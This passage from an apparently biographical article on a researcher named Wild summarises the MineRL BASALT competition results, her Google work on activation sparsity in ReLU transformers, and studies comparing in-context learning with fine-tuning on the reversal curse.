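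To rank the entries, contractors read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task, and chose the one that had done better. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that it took thousands of these comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. The organisers turned them into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates players' skill from who beats whom. They then converted each rating x into

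(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for that task. A team's final score was its average over the four tasks. The minimum of 1 in the denominator stops tiny differences from deciding the result. If σ were 0.1, an agent rated 0.3 above the mean would otherwise score 3 points for a trivial lead, but with the minimum it scores 0.3.

About 300 people registered, and ten teams entered all four tasks. Seven of them scored higher than the organisers' baseline, which used behavioural cloning. That baseline had learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one, probably because placing water was such a small fraction of the demonstrators' actions. The top three teams and the baseline scored as follows:

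| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS combined learning with hand-written rules. The team trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves, animals and water, and the rules used its output to switch between subtasks. The agent learned navigation from demonstrations, while the team scripted most of its other behaviour. KAIROS won almost entirely because of its waterfalls, and its average score on the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

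Obsidian relied only on demonstrations. The team used IQ-Learn, a method that infers the long-term value of each action from what experts do, and gave the network a memory of earlier frames. In the waterfall task, this helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the attempt there instead of wandering off.

The NotYourRL team planned to learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips, but ran out of time to collect them. Instead, the team used automatic rules that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The learned reward predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation. In the newsletter, Wild had worried that a similar shortcut, which assumes that a demonstrator gets steadily closer to a goal, would fail on videos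 that do not fit this pattern.

None of the top teams used live human feedback during training. The organisers counted demonstrations as feedback, so the competition still met its aim in a broad sense, but it was a weak test of learning from comparisons.

The agents were also far worse than people. Even the best agents succeeded much less often than humans at finding a cave, which was meant to be the easiest task. Hardly any entrants made progress on building the house. Shah and colleagues give no human success rate, and the scores only compare the entries with each other, so they don't measure the gap between agents and humans. The top three entries were so close that another round of judging might have changed their order.

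BASALT attracted 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, a sister competition whose tasks had rewards. The organisers suspected that BASALT's lack of rewards discouraged teams by making it hard to tell whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard was little help because it had too few comparisons and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

BASALT returned at NeurIPS in 2022. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), it focused this time on using human feedback to fine-tune foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Developers now routinely train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, much like the comparisons BASALT's judges made between videos.

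## Research at Google since 2021

On September 7, 2021, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced that Wild was joining Google Research. Its staff page lists her as a Research Software Engineer at Google.

She co-wrote two papers at Google about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. In 2024 she and a colleague examined which units such a network uses, and in 2025 she and nine other researchers compared two ways of giving a model new facts. Neither paper contains any claims about AI safety.

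The 2024 paper lists Wild at Google Research, which matches CHAI's announcement. The 2025 paper lists her at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, so she may have changed teams. rankdblp, an online index of computer science papers, lists both under the same author as the Sophos and CHAI papers. Such indexes sometimes merge people who share a name, so the matching employer is better evidence that the papers are by the same person. The index has nothing by Wild after 2025.

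### Which units a transformer uses

At CHAI, Wild helped study how a network's units divide into groups. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), she and Jesper Anderson looked at how many units are active. Wild is the paper's first and corresponding author.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward step expands a token's list into a much larger set of hidden units, then compresses the result. Feed-forward steps contain most of a typical language model's weights, and researchers think they are central to how the model stores facts.

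Between the expansion and the compression, the networks in this study apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Suppose a layer has four hidden units, and for one token they compute 1.2, −0.7, 0.3 and −2.1. ReLU turns these into 1.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, so two units are active. For the next token they compute −0.4, −0.1, 0.9 and −1.5, which become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, so only one is active. On average, 37.5% of the units are active per token, but 50% (the first and third) are active for at least one of the two tokens.

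Earlier research had shown that trained ReLU transformers use only a few percent of their hidden units for any one token. Wild and Anderson studied how this share changes during training and how it grows when many tokens are counted together. They trained a transformer with six layers, each with 32,768 hidden units, on text from the web. They counted the units active for each token, for at least one token in a sequence of 512, and for at least one token in a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens). The table gives these counts as percentages of each layer's units. The last two columns compare the first batch of training with the trained network.

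| Layer | Used per token | Used per sequence | Used per batch | Switched off in training | Switched on in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 22.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 3.8 | 12.2 |

The first layer uses about 1,300 units per token from a pool of only 4,400, while the last layer uses about 1,000 from a pool of more than 31,000. The negative correlation between use per token and use per batch is weak (−0.15), especially with only six layers, though Wild and Anderson call it "moderate". The pattern is much clearer without the first layer, because the last two of the remaining five have the lowest use per token and the highest per batch.

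Wild and Anderson suggest that early and late layers represent text differently. A layer could use the same units for every token, with the information in their exact values, or, at the other extreme, use units as on-off switches, with the information in which ones are on. Switches require many more units, since each carries less information and most are off at any moment. The first layer looks closer to shared units and the last two look closer to switches. Among units active at least once in a sequence, the median one was active for 13.5% of tokens in the first layer and 0.5% (two or three out of 512) in the fifth. This is still a hypothesis, because Wild and Anderson measured how often units were active, not what the units responded to.

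### Units that switch off

Researchers call a unit dead if it outputs zero for every token. Training normally stops correcting a dead unit's weights, because a tiny change to them would leave the output at zero. The usual explanation for a dead unit is that one abnormal batch accidentally pushed its weights so far that it never became active again.

Wild and Anderson doubted this for two reasons. First, some inactive units become active again because changes in earlier parts of the network alter their inputs. In the last layer, 12.2% of units were inactive in the first batch but active after training. Second, very few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights) was highest and accidents should have been most common. The number rose sharply only afterwards.

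Their tests with other learning rates complicate the second argument. The trained first layer used 37.4% of its units per batch when the peak rate was 0.001, 24.8% at 0.002, and 13.3% at 0.003, the main setting. Up to that rate, larger adjustments went with more inactive units, as the accident theory predicts, but use rose again to 19.9% at 0.005.

The two researchers also tested whether the network still needed its inactive units. At step 50,000 of a million, they identified the units that were inactive in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and fixed their outputs at zero for the rest of training. The network was as accurate as one trained normally. When they removed the same share of units at random, performance collapsed. Developers who use ReLU might therefore save a lot of computing power by removing inactive units early in training.

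It doesn't follow that the network was simply too big. Wild and Anderson trained a second one from scratch, giving each layer only as many units as it had ended up using in a first run. If those were all the network needed, it should have used nearly all of them. Instead, each layer again left a similar share unused, and the network performed substantially worse. The first layer went from 32,768 units to 7,455 and used only 1,364 of them. (In the first run it had used 22.7% of its units, compared with 13.3% in the main experiment, so the exact percentages seem to vary between runs.)

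They suspected that only a fraction of a layer's units start with random weights that suit what the layer will learn, so a smaller layer has fewer such units. The idea resembles the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Wild had covered for the Alignment Newsletter. They did not test their idea further.

The main limitations are that the networks were small and used ReLU. Many newer language models use smoother functions, which rarely produce exact zeros. Other researchers have converted such models to ReLU with little loss of performance, which encouraged Wild and Anderson because it suggests that similar patterns may exist in those models in a less visible form.

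### Learning facts from training or from a prompt

A language model can learn new facts through fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a model can draw conclusions from facts learned in each way. Wild was the fourth of its ten authors.

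They built on a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues had named the reversal curse: a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often cannot answer when asked for B's counterpart, A. The way language models train helps explain this. A model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on the sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon" increases

p(glon | femp are more dangerous than)

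The reversed question depends on a different probability, which that sentence does nothing to increase directly:

p(femp | glon are less dangerous than)

The team used invented words such as femp and glon because the model's original training data might have contained the answers for real animals. Other tests required a syllogism, such as concluding that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The largest test used a hierarchy of invented categories, modelled on real ones such as dogs and mammals, with properties that pass from each category to its members.

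The team fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on these facts. For comparison, they put the entire training set into the prompt of a Gemini model that had not seen it, so both had the same information. In-context learning was better on average at reversals and syllogisms. According to VentureBeat, models with neither fine-tuning nor the facts in their prompt did poorly, which suggests that the invented words worked as intended.

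Fine-tuned models could still manage some reversals when the fact was part of a larger structure in which other facts also pointed to the answer. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. In-context learning worked very well on Berglund's made-up celebrities, who have ordinary names, but much less well when the team replaced those names with nonsense. Because the team's tests used invented words, they may understate how useful a prompt is for realistic facts.

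In an exploratory experiment, the team taught the model an invented mathematical procedure instead of facts, including a rule that turns bˣ into xᵇ. In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but it barely improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with 18 open models in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model up to 1,024 strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, then tested whether it gave new valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on the grammar used for training, and the two methods did equally well on other grammars. They considered earlier comparisons inconclusive, partly because many had given one method more data than the other or too little training.

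This doesn't contradict the Google study, which gave both methods the same facts and tested them on unstated conclusions rather than patterns in strings. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context learning improves with model size and depends on which symbols the grammar uses. The Google team saw similar effects with the smaller Gemini model and the nonsense names. Neither method is better at everything, and the Google study best supports an advantage for in-context learning in deductions from new facts.

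### Adding the conclusions to the training data

Since the model could draw these conclusions from a prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them down and added them to the fine-tuning data. In the local version, the model receives one sentence at a time. Given "trillips are taller than zax", it might add "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, it receives the whole training set and infers what follows from combining one document with the rest.

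Fine-tuning on the expanded data worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, and VentureBeat reports that it also beat in-context learning. Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences helped. When a statement and its reversal appear together, the model can predict the second from the first and is less likely to store it in its weights.

Lampinen told VentureBeat that the method makes fine-tuning more expensive but costs less over many uses than repeating all the facts in every prompt. He gave the example of a company document that describes XYZ as an internal tool for analysing data. A model trained this way should be better at answering questions about which internal data tools exist.

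The team listed its use of nonsense words and the lack of tests on other companies' models as limitations. They expected the results to carry over, because other researchers had seen both the reversal curse and successful in-context reversals in several models. They left newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to future work.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) took up that question with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned the model on two sets of invented facts but added written-out conclusions only for the first. On the second set, this remedy gave no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. On the first set, they attributed its gains on the hardest reversals mostly to the fact that the added data contained the exact test questions. The method seems to teach the model particular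 conclusions but not how to draw new ones.

They had more success using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing about facts stored in its weights. The improvement carried over to the second set, and on some tests that required combining facts, the model did about as well as it did with everything in its prompt.

Pure reversals remained difficult. In one question, the model had to name a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, though it had only learned descriptions from names. It recalled names one at a time, recalled each person's description, and checked whether it matched. This turns a reversal into a series of forward questions, but it fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description incorrectly. The model usually failed on its first attempt and did worse than when the facts were in its prompt. Without written reasoning, the fine-tuned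 model failed even with 16 attempts.

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict during training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reused the invented comparisons from the 2025 study. They trained Google's Gemma 3 model to predict a complete sentence after seeing a copy with some words hidden. Accuracy on reversals was close to zero after ordinary training, but with hidden words it was 16.7% on the invented comparisons and 45.0% on the made-up celebrities. When the team never hid the first name in the sentence, which is the answer to the reversed question, accuracy fell to zero on both.

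Even the models that succeeded seemed to store a fact and its reversal separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations for the two directions and found that they remained far apart. In Gemma, a classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its reversal from a fact paired with an unrelated one. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the model may still connect the two directions nonlinearly.
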